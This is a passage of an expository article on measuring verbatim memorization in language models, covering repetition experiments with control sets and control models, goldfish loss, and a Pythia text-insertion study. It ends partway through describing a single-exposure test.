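# Continued pretraining on repeated text as a controlled experiment on memorization

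## Memorization, repetition and the need for a control

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which researchers call memorization. This matters for privacy and copyright because training data can include phone numbers and newspaper archives. The best-known cause is repetition. A model is more likely to reproduce a text that occurs many times in its training data than one that occurs once. It is harder to tell how much of this effect comes from repetition itself, because frequently copied texts tend to be unusual in other ways too. To separate repetition from these other differences, researchers can take an existing model, train it further on some texts once and on others several times, leave out a comparable set as a control, and then test which texts the model can reproduce.

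### How a language model trains

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true next token, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

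Training proceeds in steps, each on a batch of texts, typically a few hundred or a thousand sequences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write one step as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

θ stands for the parameters, Bₜ for the batch and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets how far the parameters move in the opposite direction. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of training and then lower it gradually, so a text's effect depends on when it appears in the run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at some step, and an epoch is one pass over a given set of texts.

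Pretraining starts from random parameters and applies this procedure to a very large corpus. Continued pretraining starts from a checkpoint and applies the same procedure to additional ordinary text, which takes a small fraction of the compute.

### Two meanings of memorization

The more common definition is verbatim extraction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tests for it by prompting the model with the beginning of a training text and taking the most probable token at each step. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. The paper's tests required the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, without an error. The exact match rate is the share of texts that pass such a test.

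Extraction is easy to measure and close to what a copyright holder worries about, but it does not show that the model needed to train on the text to produce it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch, deleted the 50-token sequences that each could complete from the data, and trained again from scratch. One prompt ended "Friday, December 19 Saturday, December 20 Sunday,". Although the filter had removed every window of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, the retrained model correctly continued with December 21 and the days after it, as anyone who knows the calendar could.

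With this strict filter, the second model still reproduced about 1% of the deleted sequences. With a filter that removed only exact copies, the figure was about 40%, but many of those sequences were website templates and well-known passages whose near copies remained in the data. Liu and colleagues found near copies of every reproduced sequence they looked up. The strict filter also discarded about 31% of the training tokens, so the two models' training data differed by much more than the deleted sequences.

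The other definition builds the comparison in. Counterfactual memorization of a text x is

Y(trained on x) − Y(not trained on x)

where Y is any measure of how well the model predicts x, such as the log-probability of the text or success in an extraction test. Lesci and colleagues point out that an extraction test amounts to the same formula with the second term set to zero. That is a fair assumption for a long and intricate passage, which no model would write by chance. For a short or regular one it mixes up memorization with how easy the text is to predict.

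Bayes' rule shows where the mixing happens. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, write the probability of a continuation s after a prompt p as

P(s | p) = P(p | s) · P(s) / P(p)

P(s | p) can be high because s belongs to this particular prompt or because s is common everywhere. For example, a model may well complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", whatever murders its training data described. Tiwari and colleagues therefore compare P(s | p) with the average probability of s after many unrelated prompts. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an extraction test had labelled as memorized failed this check. The percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, and the check is a substitute for measuring the counterfactual by retraining models.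 On 50 texts for which they did retrain models, the two scores correlated at 0.71.

### What duplicate counts can establish

Carlini and colleagues provided early evidence on repetition by counting how often sequences occurred in the Pile, the 825-gigabyte corpus of web pages, books, code and other text used to train the GPT-Neo models. They divided the counts from 2 to about 900 into ranges, drew 1,000 sequences from each, and ran the extraction test on all of them. The share of extractable sequences rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, so each doubling of the number of copies added about the same number of percentage points.

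However, those counts were observed in the corpus rather than assigned by an experimenter. Whatever causes a text to occur 800 times in a web corpus often also makes it easy to predict. For example, the sequences that GPT-Neo models of every size completed included the Apache and GNU software licences and a standard cookie notice. Such texts circulate in many slightly different versions, which an exact count misses, and they use set phrases that also appear in other documents. A rising curve therefore combines the effect of repetition with differences in the kind of text found in each range of counts.

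In one case, the kind of text affected memorization more than the number of copies did. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on T5, a model family that learns by filling gaps in text, and its training corpus, C4. Sequences with 138 to 158 copies had a memorization rate of at least 6.2%, while those with 159 to 196 copies stayed below 5.1%, a difference well outside the statistical error. The researchers read the sequences and found that most of those with 138 to 158 copies consisted mainly of whitespace.

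GPT-2, a model of similar design trained on a different web corpus, served as a control. It completed about 6% of the Pile sequences, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of comparable size, so most of the 40% must depend on GPT-Neo's training data. But GPT-2 is a poor substitute for a GPT-Neo trained without these particular sequences. GPT-2's corpus may contain the same licences, and GPT-Neo also trained on the Pile's other material, including computer code, which would help it complete similar text even without training on the sequence being tested.

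Better evidence came from models that another team had trained on C4 with and without its duplicates. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the extraction rate was 3.6% in the model trained on the full data and 1.2% in the one trained after exact deduplication. Removing duplicates lowered the extraction rate, so copies do matter. But deduplication removes all the surplus copies of every text at once, so this comparison cannot show how much the fourth or the fortieth copy contributes.

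### The counterfactual at full price

The direct way to fill in the missing term is to train models without the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* for about two million documents from each of three corpora. They trained 400 models per corpus, each with about 112 million parameters and each on a random quarter of the documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. They needed many models because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, and the resulting variation between runs hides the effect of one document when only two models are compared. A document's score is the average share of its tokens that the first group predicts correctly, minus the average for the second.

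The same 400 models are used for every document, so the method doesn't need a separate set for each one. To find out how many models were necessary, Zhang and colleagues compared document rankings from separate groups of models. The rankings from small groups differed, and agreement between groups levelled off only at about 96 models per group.

Their scores tended to fall as the number of near copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39 among documents that had at least one near copy in the corpus. A news item printed in capitals scored 0.65, whereas pages that a financial website had generated from a template scored about 0.04. The correlation is negative because of how the score is defined. When a model's random quarter leaves out one copy of a widely copied text, it usually contains some of the others, so the "untrained" models have in effect trained on that text too. To measure the effect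 of repetition, an experiment has to withhold all the copies together.

The result also describes a kind of model rather than a particular one, because it averages over starting parameters and data orders, and any one of the 400 models may differ from the average. Lesci and colleagues call this architectural memorization. Zhang and colleagues trained each model for 60 epochs on a small corpus, far more passes than large models usually make. Researchers cannot retrain a particular model of several billion parameters hundreds of times to find out what it has memorized, and scores from small models do not show this either.

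Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, removed the noise in another way, by making the runs identical up to a single batch. They trained 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters, in four versions for each of eight seeds (a seed fixes the starting parameters and the data order). The versions differed in one row of the 256-row batch at step 200 of 9,536. That row contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a matching passage about an invented person, random characters, or its ordinary text. Fifty steps later, models trained on one person's passage predicted it better than models trained on the other's, by 0.044 units of loss for the real person and 0.039 for the invented one, or about 4% higher probability per token on average. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no difference, although their test could have missed effects smaller than 0.025 for the invented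 person and 0.079 for the real one. The experiment took 32 full training runs of a very small model and gave the counterfactual for only two readable passages, at one dose and one point in training.

### The cheaper design

Continued pretraining gets around most of this expense by giving up the effect for each single text and measuring averages over groups. In outline the experiment has four steps:

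1. Collect texts of the same kind and distribute them at random over several buckets.
2. Assign each bucket a dose, the number of times its texts will appear in training. One bucket, the control set, gets a dose of zero.
3. Load a checkpoint and train it further, with every text appearing as often as its dose prescribes.
4. Test all the buckets, the control set included, with prompts of the same form and the same measure.

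Randomization addresses the confounding in duplicate counts by putting templates, famous passages and hard texts in every bucket in about equal proportions, so the dose is no longer correlated with the kind of text. The effect of a dose d is then the average of Y in the bucket with dose d minus the average of Y in the control set. If a model completed 3% of the control texts and 20% of the texts with eight exposures, the eight exposures would account for 17 percentage points, apart from chance differences between buckets. Large buckets keep those differences small. Since all the buckets go through the same run, the estimate applies to that one model.

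The checkpoint may have trained on some of these texts before the experiment began, which limits what the difference means. Randomization spreads this prior exposure evenly between the groups but does not remove it. The experiment therefore measures only what eight further exposures add, and they cannot improve recall of a text that the model could already recite.

The other condition is that training on one bucket does not affect performance on the others. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) formalize this for experiments that share a training run by requiring that the outcome of each have the same distribution whether or not the others take place. They checked this by continuing the pretraining of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 checkpoint with the data of one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of all the others. Their ten experiments showed no detectable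 interaction, though they note that the check does not suit the one on verbatim memorization. Closely related material did interact, as training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set by 6.2 percentage points. Such spillover between similar texts would also raise performance on the control set and make the effect of repetition look smaller than it is.

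The number of repetitions also has to differ between texts within one run. In *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, Ishihara and Takahashi (2024) instead repeated a whole corpus. They trained a small GPT-2 model on articles from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei and saved it after 1, 5, 15, 30 and 60 epochs. They tested each saved version on 1,000 of the articles by giving it the free opening and comparing its continuation with the paywalled text. The longest exact match grew from 25 to 48 characters. Average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 after one epoch to 0.23 after five and 0.24 after thirty.

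At each checkpoint, the model had seen every test article the same number of times, so exposure to each article rose in step with the total amount of training. After five epochs, the model had seen each article five times, but it had also had five times as much practice as after one epoch with the style, company names and stock phrases of a financial newspaper. It would probably continue an unseen article better too. Validation loss barely moved between epochs 20 and 60, which suggests that general improvement was over by then. However, most of the gain in similarity came before epoch 5, and Ishihara and Takahashi don't report validation loss for that period.

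The longest match Ishihara and Takahashi found is a sentence from a stock-market report about large block trades worth roughly 6.5 billion yen. The models saved after 15, 30 and 60 epochs all reproduced its first 48 characters, then each gave a different wrong amount. Ishihara and Takahashi report that the pattern occurs only once in the corpus, yet the output looks more like a formula with a blank to fill than like the recall of one article, which shows how hard the two are to tell apart.

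The general-purpose Japanese models used for comparison had trained on other data, so they could not show how 60 epochs of Nikkei articles affect results for an article outside the training set. A separate test in the same study measured whether the model's probabilities could be used to distinguish training articles from unseen ones. With 128-word excerpts, the chance that a training article scored higher than an unseen one was 55% after one epoch and 60% after 60 epochs, compared with 50% for guessing. But the unseen articles dated from January 2023 and the training articles from 2021, so the two groups differed in what was in the news as well as in whether the model had trained on them. Holding back a random share of the 2021 articles before training would have avoided this problem.

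## Wikipedia articles repeated up to six times in models of 1 to 405 billion parameters

In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) applied this design to seven models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Most of the paper is about AxoNN, software that spreads the training of one model over thousands of processors, and the memorization experiment demonstrates what such software makes possible. They hypothesized that models above a certain size memorize some documents in a single pass, which they call catastrophic memorization. If they are right, a model could reproduce private or copyrighted text even if its developer removed every duplicate from the training data.

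### The experiment

Singh and colleagues randomly assigned English Wikipedia articles of at least 2,048 tokens to four buckets of 200. They trained models on the articles in three of the buckets one, four and six times, respectively, and kept the fourth as a control. The models were TinyLlama (1 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion).

The continued pretraining took 100 steps, each on a batch of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The total was about 26 million tokens, compared with trillions in a modern model's original training. For the first 50 steps, the models trained on other Wikipedia articles while the learning rate rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴. This warm-up let each model adapt to Wikipedia's style and layout before any of the test articles appeared. Over the next 50 steps, the training data included the three buckets, and the learning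 rate fell to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Afterwards, the researchers prompted each model with the beginning of every article and had it write the last 50 tokens. An article counted as memorized only if all 50 were correct. If the sequences were exactly 2,048 tokens long, the prompt contained the other 1,998. The test therefore shows only that a model can finish an article when given nearly all of it, although Singh and colleagues write of models memorizing entire documents.

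Each model of up to 13 billion parameters had five trials, each 70-billion-parameter model had three, and the 405-billion-parameter model had one.

### Results by model size

Models of up to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of the articles on average, or fewer than two in a bucket of 200, even after six passes. After six passes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reproduced 47% of the endings, and the Llama 3.1 model of the same size reproduced 67%. Models of this size memorized roughly 5% after a single pass. The 405-billion-parameter model learned more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, but it could already complete more than 10% of the control articles.

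The jump appears within each family, so differences between the two families cannot explain it. Llama 2 went from under 1% at 13 billion parameters to 47% at 70 billion, and Llama 3.1 went from under 1% at 8 billion to 67% at 70 billion.

The increase looks abrupt partly because the test counts a single wrong token among 50 as a failure. If a model gets each token right with the same probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p⁵⁰. This is just under 1% for p = 0.91 and 47% for p = 0.985. Real articles vary and their tokens are not independent, but the example shows how a moderate gain in accuracy per token can look like a new ability appearing suddenly. The experiment also included no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its results fit a threshold in that range and a steady improvement hidden by the exact match rate equally well. The average loss on the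 last 50 tokens, or the number of correct tokens before the first error, would help distinguish the two.

### What the control bucket revealed

The 405-billion-parameter model could finish more than 20 of 200 articles (over 10%) that the experiment had never trained it on. Without a control set, a researcher would have attributed these completions to the experiment's training, and the result for a single pass would have looked like strong evidence of catastrophic memorization.

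The model probably memorized these articles during its original training. Singh and colleagues conclude this too, treating it as certain that Llama 3.1's training data included Wikipedia. However, they tested the control set after the 100 steps of training, so the figure also includes any effect of training on other Wikipedia articles. It also includes endings that a good model could predict without having memorized them. Both belong in a baseline for the other buckets, but also testing the unmodified checkpoint would better measure what the model remembered from pretraining.

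Meta had tested the same model for memorization before release. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it reproduced 1.13% of sampled training sequences in a test with 50-token sequences and 3.91% in a test with 1,000-token sequences. These rates are averages over many kinds of training data, weighted by how common each kind is, so they are consistent with a higher rate for Wikipedia, which many other websites copy. The tests also used different prompts. Still, the gap shows that a company's overall memorization rate is a poor guide to the baseline in a particular experiment.

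A high baseline also leaves less room for the dose to have an effect, since the 405-billion model could probably already finish about a tenth of the articles in every bucket. One correction is to divide the gain by the share of articles that were still open:

(r_d − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

Here r_d is the match rate at dose d and r₀ is the rate in the control set. If the rate rose from 10% to 40%, the difference would be 30 percentage points, but training would have produced a match for a third of the 90% of articles that the model could not already finish. This correction assumes that the model can still finish every article it could finish before training.

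Control rates close to zero in the smaller models don't rule out prior exposure. A model may already have learned an article well enough to get 45 of the last 50 tokens right, and one more pass could then teach it the other five. *Memorization: A Close Look at Books* (2025) provides independent evidence that 70-billion-parameter models retain long passages from their original training. It compared text generated by Llama models with the books the text was supposed to continue. Llama 3 70B showed the strongest memorization, and Llama 3.1 70B showed less but still a substantial amount. Both models produced very little matching text for two books published after 2023.

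The 5% after one pass is therefore the result of one *further* pass over articles the models had probably already trained on. Testing whether a single exposure can ever be enough for memorization requires text that is new to the model, such as the recent web pages that Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted into training in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*.

Prior exposure also complicates the comparison between 47% for Llama 2 and 67% for Llama 3.1 at the same size. The later model may learn faster, or it may have started out knowing the articles better. Llama 3.1 also has a larger token vocabulary, so 50 of its tokens usually cover more text than 50 of Llama 2's, which should make its test slightly harder. Measuring each model's loss on all four buckets before the experiment would have shown whether Llama 3.1 started ahead, and by how much.

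### Dose, recency and the share of the batch

Showing an article six times instead of once changes more than the number of exposures. The 50 steps with test articles contained 50 × 128 = 6,400 sequences. If each copy of an article filled one sequence, the three buckets of 200 articles, shown one, four and six times, took up 200 × (1 + 4 + 6) = 2,200 sequences. That is about 34% of the total, or an average of 44 of the 128 sequences in each batch.

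Singh and colleagues do not state the order in which the articles appeared. If it was random, articles with a higher dose probably also had their last exposure closer to the test. The last of d random points in a stretch of 50 steps falls on average at step 50 × d/(d + 1), which gives the following results.

| Dose | Training slots | Share of the 6,400 slots | Average step of last exposure | Articles with an exposure in the last 10 steps |
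|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3% | 25 | 20% |
| 4 | 800 | 13% | 40 | 59% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 19% | 43 | 74% |

Models partly forget what they learned earlier in a run, as in the experiment by Speck and Shepard. A typical article seen once had 25 steps of other training after it, while a typical article seen six times had only 7 after its last exposure. This 18-step difference may explain some of the difference in match rates.

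Recency alone probably cannot explain the whole result, though. Suppose that only the last exposure to an article matters. An article shown six times then has six chances to appear at a favourable moment instead of one, which can raise the success rate at most sixfold, from 5% to 30%. The 70-billion-parameter models reached 47% (Llama 2) and 67% (Llama 3.1). Recency could explain those rates only if the rates after one exposure were at least 8% and 11%. The exposures must therefore have built on one another, provided that the order was random. The argument fails if the researchers instead showed the one-exposure articles early and kept repeating the six-exposure articles until the end.

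The learning rate also fell during training. If it fell linearly, the rate at step 43 was about 40% of the rate at step 25, so the last exposure of a six-dose article would have changed the parameters less than the only exposure of a typical one-dose article. But there was also less training afterwards to undo the change, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

Because the length of the run is fixed, the copies of an article are closer together when it is repeated more often. With six exposures in 50 steps, the model saw an article again after about seven steps on average, or roughly 900 other sequences. In ordinary pretraining, millions of documents may lie between two copies of a text. The experiment therefore measures the effect of closely spaced repetition. Repeated text also made up so much of the training mix that it might have harmed the model in general. Spreading the same 2,200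 exposures over 5,000 steps would lower their share of the mix to about 0.3% and bring the spacing closer to that of pretraining, but would take a hundred times the compute. To separate the effect of the number of exposures from that of recency, researchers could schedule every article's last exposure within the same few steps and vary only the number of earlier exposures.

### One recipe for all sizes

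All seven models were trained with the same batch size and learning rates, which may not be a fair comparison because developers usually choose lower learning rates for larger models. For example, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for one of 8 billion. The Swiss AI Initiative's open models had peak rates of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ at 8 billion parameters and 1 × 10⁻⁵ at 70 billion, according to the technical report *Apertus* (2025). Their developers used another optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and later suspected that the rate for the larger model had been too low, so the exact numbers don't apply here. Still, a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is ordinary for a model of 1 billion parameters and looks high for one of 70 billion.

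Singh and colleagues suggest that the shared settings explain why the 405-billion model learned more slowly than the 70-billion models. This is plausible, but the same settings could also have made the 70-billion models look better or the 13-billion model look worse. The 405-billion result is also uncertain because it comes from one trial with 200 articles per bucket. The experiment compares how models of different sizes respond to one particular recipe. Researchers would need to try several learning rates at each size to find out how much the models memorize under settings that suit them.

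There is other evidence that size itself matters. Xu and colleagues trained their models from random parameters, so none had benefited from earlier training, and the larger ones needed fewer exposures to reproduce book excerpts. The 8-billion-parameter model needed the fewest despite its lower learning rate. They guessed that a 70-billion-parameter model might memorize a text after two or three exposures. This guess extrapolates from three much smaller models, but it is compatible with the results of Singh and colleagues, who found few matches after one pass and many after six.

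### Goldfish loss

The same buckets can also show whether a change in training prevents memorization. Singh and colleagues tested a method called goldfish loss, which several of them had helped to develop. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, introduced it as a small change to ordinary next-token training. It works as follows:

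1. For each token in a training text, the software takes the h tokens before it and feeds them to a hash function. This function turns any input into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. If the number is below 1/k, the software masks the token that follows. With k = 4, it masks about a quarter of all tokens.
3. The model processes the whole text, including the masked tokens, and assigns a probability to every next token as usual.
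4. The software computes the loss from the unmasked tokens only, so the model never receives a correction for its predictions of the masked ones.

In symbols, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where Gᵢ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of unmasked tokens. When the model later tries to reproduce the text, it has to predict the masked tokens from its general knowledge. Sooner or later it gets one wrong, and from then on it is continuing a different text.

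Small error rates add up quickly. In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model that predicts every token of a memorized text with probability 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If the probability is only 0.95 for every third token, the figure drops to about 1%. For a 16-token passage, the same change only lowers it from 98% to 75%, so the method protects long passages much better than short ones such as phone numbers.

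The hash makes the mask consistent because the same h preceding tokens always lead to the same decision. If the software chose a fresh random quarter of the tokens each time, a token would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of staying masked through all six exposures, and the model would soon have trained on the whole text. Masking every fourth position would also mask different tokens when a passage appears at different places in different documents. With h = 7, the model might never learn that "Power" completes the name of the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. With a very large h, tokens near the start of a document don't have enough text before them to compute the hash. Hans and colleagues recommend h = 13.

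### Tests with repeated Wikipedia articles

To make memorization as likely as possible, Hans and colleagues first continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 epochs on just 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles with the ordinary loss and none with goldfish loss at k = 4. In the later size comparison, the 7-billion model memorized almost nothing after six passes, but the ordinary run shows that it can memorize most articles after 100. The two experiments also differed in other settings, including the constant learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ used in the 100-epoch runs.

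In a more realistic test, they trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each, and trained a control model without the passages. For k = 3 and k = 4, the overlap between the models' output and the original passages was mostly in the same range as the control model's. With the hashed mask and k = 4, none of the 2,000 reproductions was perfect, and 81% first went wrong at a masked token, where the method is expected to cause errors.

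The other 19% went wrong at unmasked tokens. In one example, the prompt was the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, cut off just before "you very much". The model trained with the ordinary loss continued with the original sentence. The goldfish model wrote "you", ended the sentence there and invented its own description of the Dursleys. It missed "very" even though that token was not masked, so masking can weaken recall of neighbouring words too.

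A model can retain clear traces of a text even when no extraction test recovers it. Hans and colleagues measured this with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's loss on a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. One version also considers how much a standard program can compress the text. On goldfish models with k = 4, this version identified 88.5% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of unseen ones. On models trained with the ordinary loss, it identified almost all of the training passages. The goldfish models also produced paraphrases much closer in meaning to the training texts than the control model's output was. Goldfish loss therefore largely prevents verbatim extraction, but counterfactual memorization remains.

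Singh and colleagues repeated their experiment with k = 2 and h = 13. After six passes, the match rates of the 70-billion-parameter models fell from 47% and 67% to about the level of the control set. This is the strongest evidence for the method at that size, because the same models were trained on the same kind of data with and without it. But k = 2 is a severe setting that masks about 25 of the last 50 tokens. A model that predicted each masked token correctly 80% of the time would get all of them right in only 0.4% of cases. The exact match rate also doesn't count an article reproduced with one word changed.

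The 405-billion-parameter model also stayed near its control level, but its match rate rose slightly with the dose. Singh and colleagues attribute this to prior exposure. Meta had already trained the model on Wikipedia with the masked tokens counted in the loss, so the model could draw on memory as well as general knowledge to predict them. If it already knew an article fairly well, training on the unmasked half could supply what it still lacked to produce a match.

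This makes the test weak evidence both for and against goldfish loss in very large models. The method is supposed to apply from a model's first exposure to a text onwards, so the small rise does not show that it fails at this size. The low final rate is not strong evidence that it works, because the 405-billion-parameter model learned slowly even with the ordinary loss, which left less new memorization to prevent, and a return to the control level still left more than 10% of the articles extractable. A fair test at this size would use articles written after Meta collected the training data.

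### Tests in training from scratch

Training from random parameters avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, most of them from educational web pages and about 2% from Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books. They repeated some book excerpts up to 128 times and trained two versions of each model, one with the ordinary loss and one with goldfish loss. For goldfish loss, they masked only 2% of the tokens (k = 50) and set h to 50.

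Xu and colleagues measured recall with ROUGE-L, the length of the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the original's length. For continuations of 500 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most excerpts after 128 exposures. With goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4. Unrelated texts score about 0.18, so scores near 0.4 could still reflect some recall, and Xu and colleagues note that scores still tended to rise with model size and the number of exposures.

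The light mask had little effect on the models' general ability. The 8-billion-parameter goldfish model predicted a standard set of Wikipedia text slightly better than its ordinary counterpart. Heavier masks require more training text. With k = 4, Hans and colleagues needed 26.7 billion tokens to give the model the 20 billion unmasked tokens that ordinary training would use. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) reports outside tests of their models, in which smaller values of k reduced memorization more but made the models worse at predicting text.

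Goldfish loss also helps in later training, though less reliably when texts repeat. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that it reduced memorization in a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Combining it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, reduced memorization further, especially when the data contained duplicates.

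The largest application of goldfish loss is in the Apertus models, whose developers used it throughout pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, again with k = 50 and h = 50. They added book excerpts from Project Gutenberg to the training data, with up to 128 exposures each. *Apertus* reports that the models of 8 and 70 billion parameters scored about 0.18 on average at every number of exposures, the same as on a control set of excerpts they had not trained on. At 128 exposures, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.188, compared with 0.178 on the control set.

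It is difficult to say how much of this is due to goldfish loss, because no Apertus model of either size was trained on the same data with the ordinary loss. The copies were also spread over trillions of tokens, and the last appeared before the final 3 trillion, so dilution and forgetting might have kept the scores low even without masking.

The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 excerpts, which scored 0.7 or higher. All came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Such works also appear many times in the rest of the training data, so the model saw them far more often than the assigned dose. Those other copies had slightly different formatting. The Gutenberg excerpts had a line break about every 21 tokens, so any window of 50 tokens contained at least one. A web page with line breaks in other places gives different hashes and therefore a different mask.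 A 500-token passage has about ten masked tokens in each version, but if the two masks are unrelated, on average only 0.2 tokens are masked in both. A model trained on both versions has therefore usually trained on every token.

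## New passages inserted into Pythia's training, with a second model as control

Before the Wikipedia experiment, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) had tested single and repeated exposures to new text, using passages written after the model's training data cutoff. As a control, they trained a second model without the passages. They concluded that verbatim memorization takes a good deal of repetition, and that the apparent memorization of a text after one exposure "is likely an illusion".

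The experiment used Pythia, a family of models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, along with the training data in its exact order. A researcher can therefore load the checkpoint from step 80,000 and continue training on the batches that came next in the original run.

### Two runs from one checkpoint

The control model continues training from a Pythia checkpoint on ordinary Pile data. The treatment model starts from the same checkpoint and trains on the same data in the same order, except that a new passage replaces one example at fixed intervals, such as every 50,000 examples.

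Huang, Yang and Potts collected 100 passages of 256 tokens each, all published after the Pile's 2020 cutoff. They came from Wikipedia, BBC News, research papers, quotations from novels, and code in three programming languages released after that date. A recent article can still quote an old one, so they also searched for each passage in an index of the Pile built from 50-character strings. This index sometimes reports false matches but never misses a real one, so they checked the reported matches with a second tool. No passage shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a shuffled version of every passage, with the same tokens in random order, which leaves almost no grammar or meaning to help prediction.

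To measure recall, they prompted the model with pieces of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from all over a passage, had it generate 64 tokens each time, and recorded the longest run of correct tokens. They skipped prompts that already contained the start of the continuation. This measure registers partial recall, which an exact match rate misses. But because it takes the best of several hundred attempts, even a model that has never trained on the passage will guess a few tokens correctly somewhere. A run of five or ten tokens therefore means little without the control model's result.

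### What a second model adds to a control set

A control set consists of other texts, so comparisons with it work only for averages over large buckets. A control model gives the missing term of counterfactual memorization, Y(not trained on x), for the same text x, so researchers can compare the two models on a single passage or even a single token. If the treatment model wrote 20 correct tokens of a passage and the control model wrote 6, the passage's difficulty would not explain the difference of 14.

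The two runs share their starting parameters and nearly all their data, which removes most of the random variation that forced Zhang and colleagues to train 400 models. Some variation remains because small differences between the runs can grow as training continues.

A control model doubles the training compute, while a control set requires only some extra prompts. The control model also lacked all of the four to ten passages that Huang, Yang and Potts inserted into each run with repeated exposures. If training on one passage improved recall of another, the measured effect of the second passage would include this spillover. Testing a few passages held out of both runs would reveal it. Neither kind of control removes prior exposure, so the passages had to be new.

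Because the two models were nearly identical, the researchers could also copy internal activations from a 160-million-parameter treatment model into its control model while both processed the same prompt. The control model then often produced the next one or two tokens of a passage the treatment model had memorized, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the transplants that produced the next token also worked when the control model's own components did the layer's computation. Huang, Yang and Potts take this as evidence that recall depends heavily on general language ability and that memorized passages are not stored in a single place that could be deleted.

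### The optimizer's running averages

A checkpoint of the parameters is not quite enough to resume training. The usual optimizer, AdamW, also keeps two running averages for every parameter. Leaving out a small term that shrinks the parameters, one step is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where g is the current gradient, m averages recent gradients and v averages their squares. The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000. As Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, the division means that a text has a strong influence only if its gradients are large compared with recent ones.

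After a reset, the optimizer has no recent gradients to average. At the first step m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so m̂/√v̂ is 1 or −1, and every parameter moves by the full learning rate however small its gradient is. Later in a run, gradients from different batches partly cancel out in m. If they were pure noise, a typical movement would be about 0.23 times the learning rate, so the first update after a reset is roughly four times too large. The first batch also has too much influence on later updates. Its gradient makes up 47% of the corrected average at the second step and 30% at the third. Over all steps, its total weight is about three times that of a batch in the middle of a run.

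Pythia's developers did not publish the optimizer's running averages, so Huang, Yang and Potts rebuilt them. They loaded an earlier checkpoint, trained it with a fresh optimizer on the next million examples of the original data, and kept only the resulting averages. They then combined these with the checkpoint they wanted to study. They did this for the experiments with repeated passages but used a fresh optimizer for the single-exposure test.

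### One exposure

For that test, the researchers inserted a passage into the first batch, continued training for 200 steps and measured recall every 10 steps. They used the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models at step 80,000, with batches of 8, 32 or 128 sequences. They tested 16 of the passages, each cut to 224 tokens.

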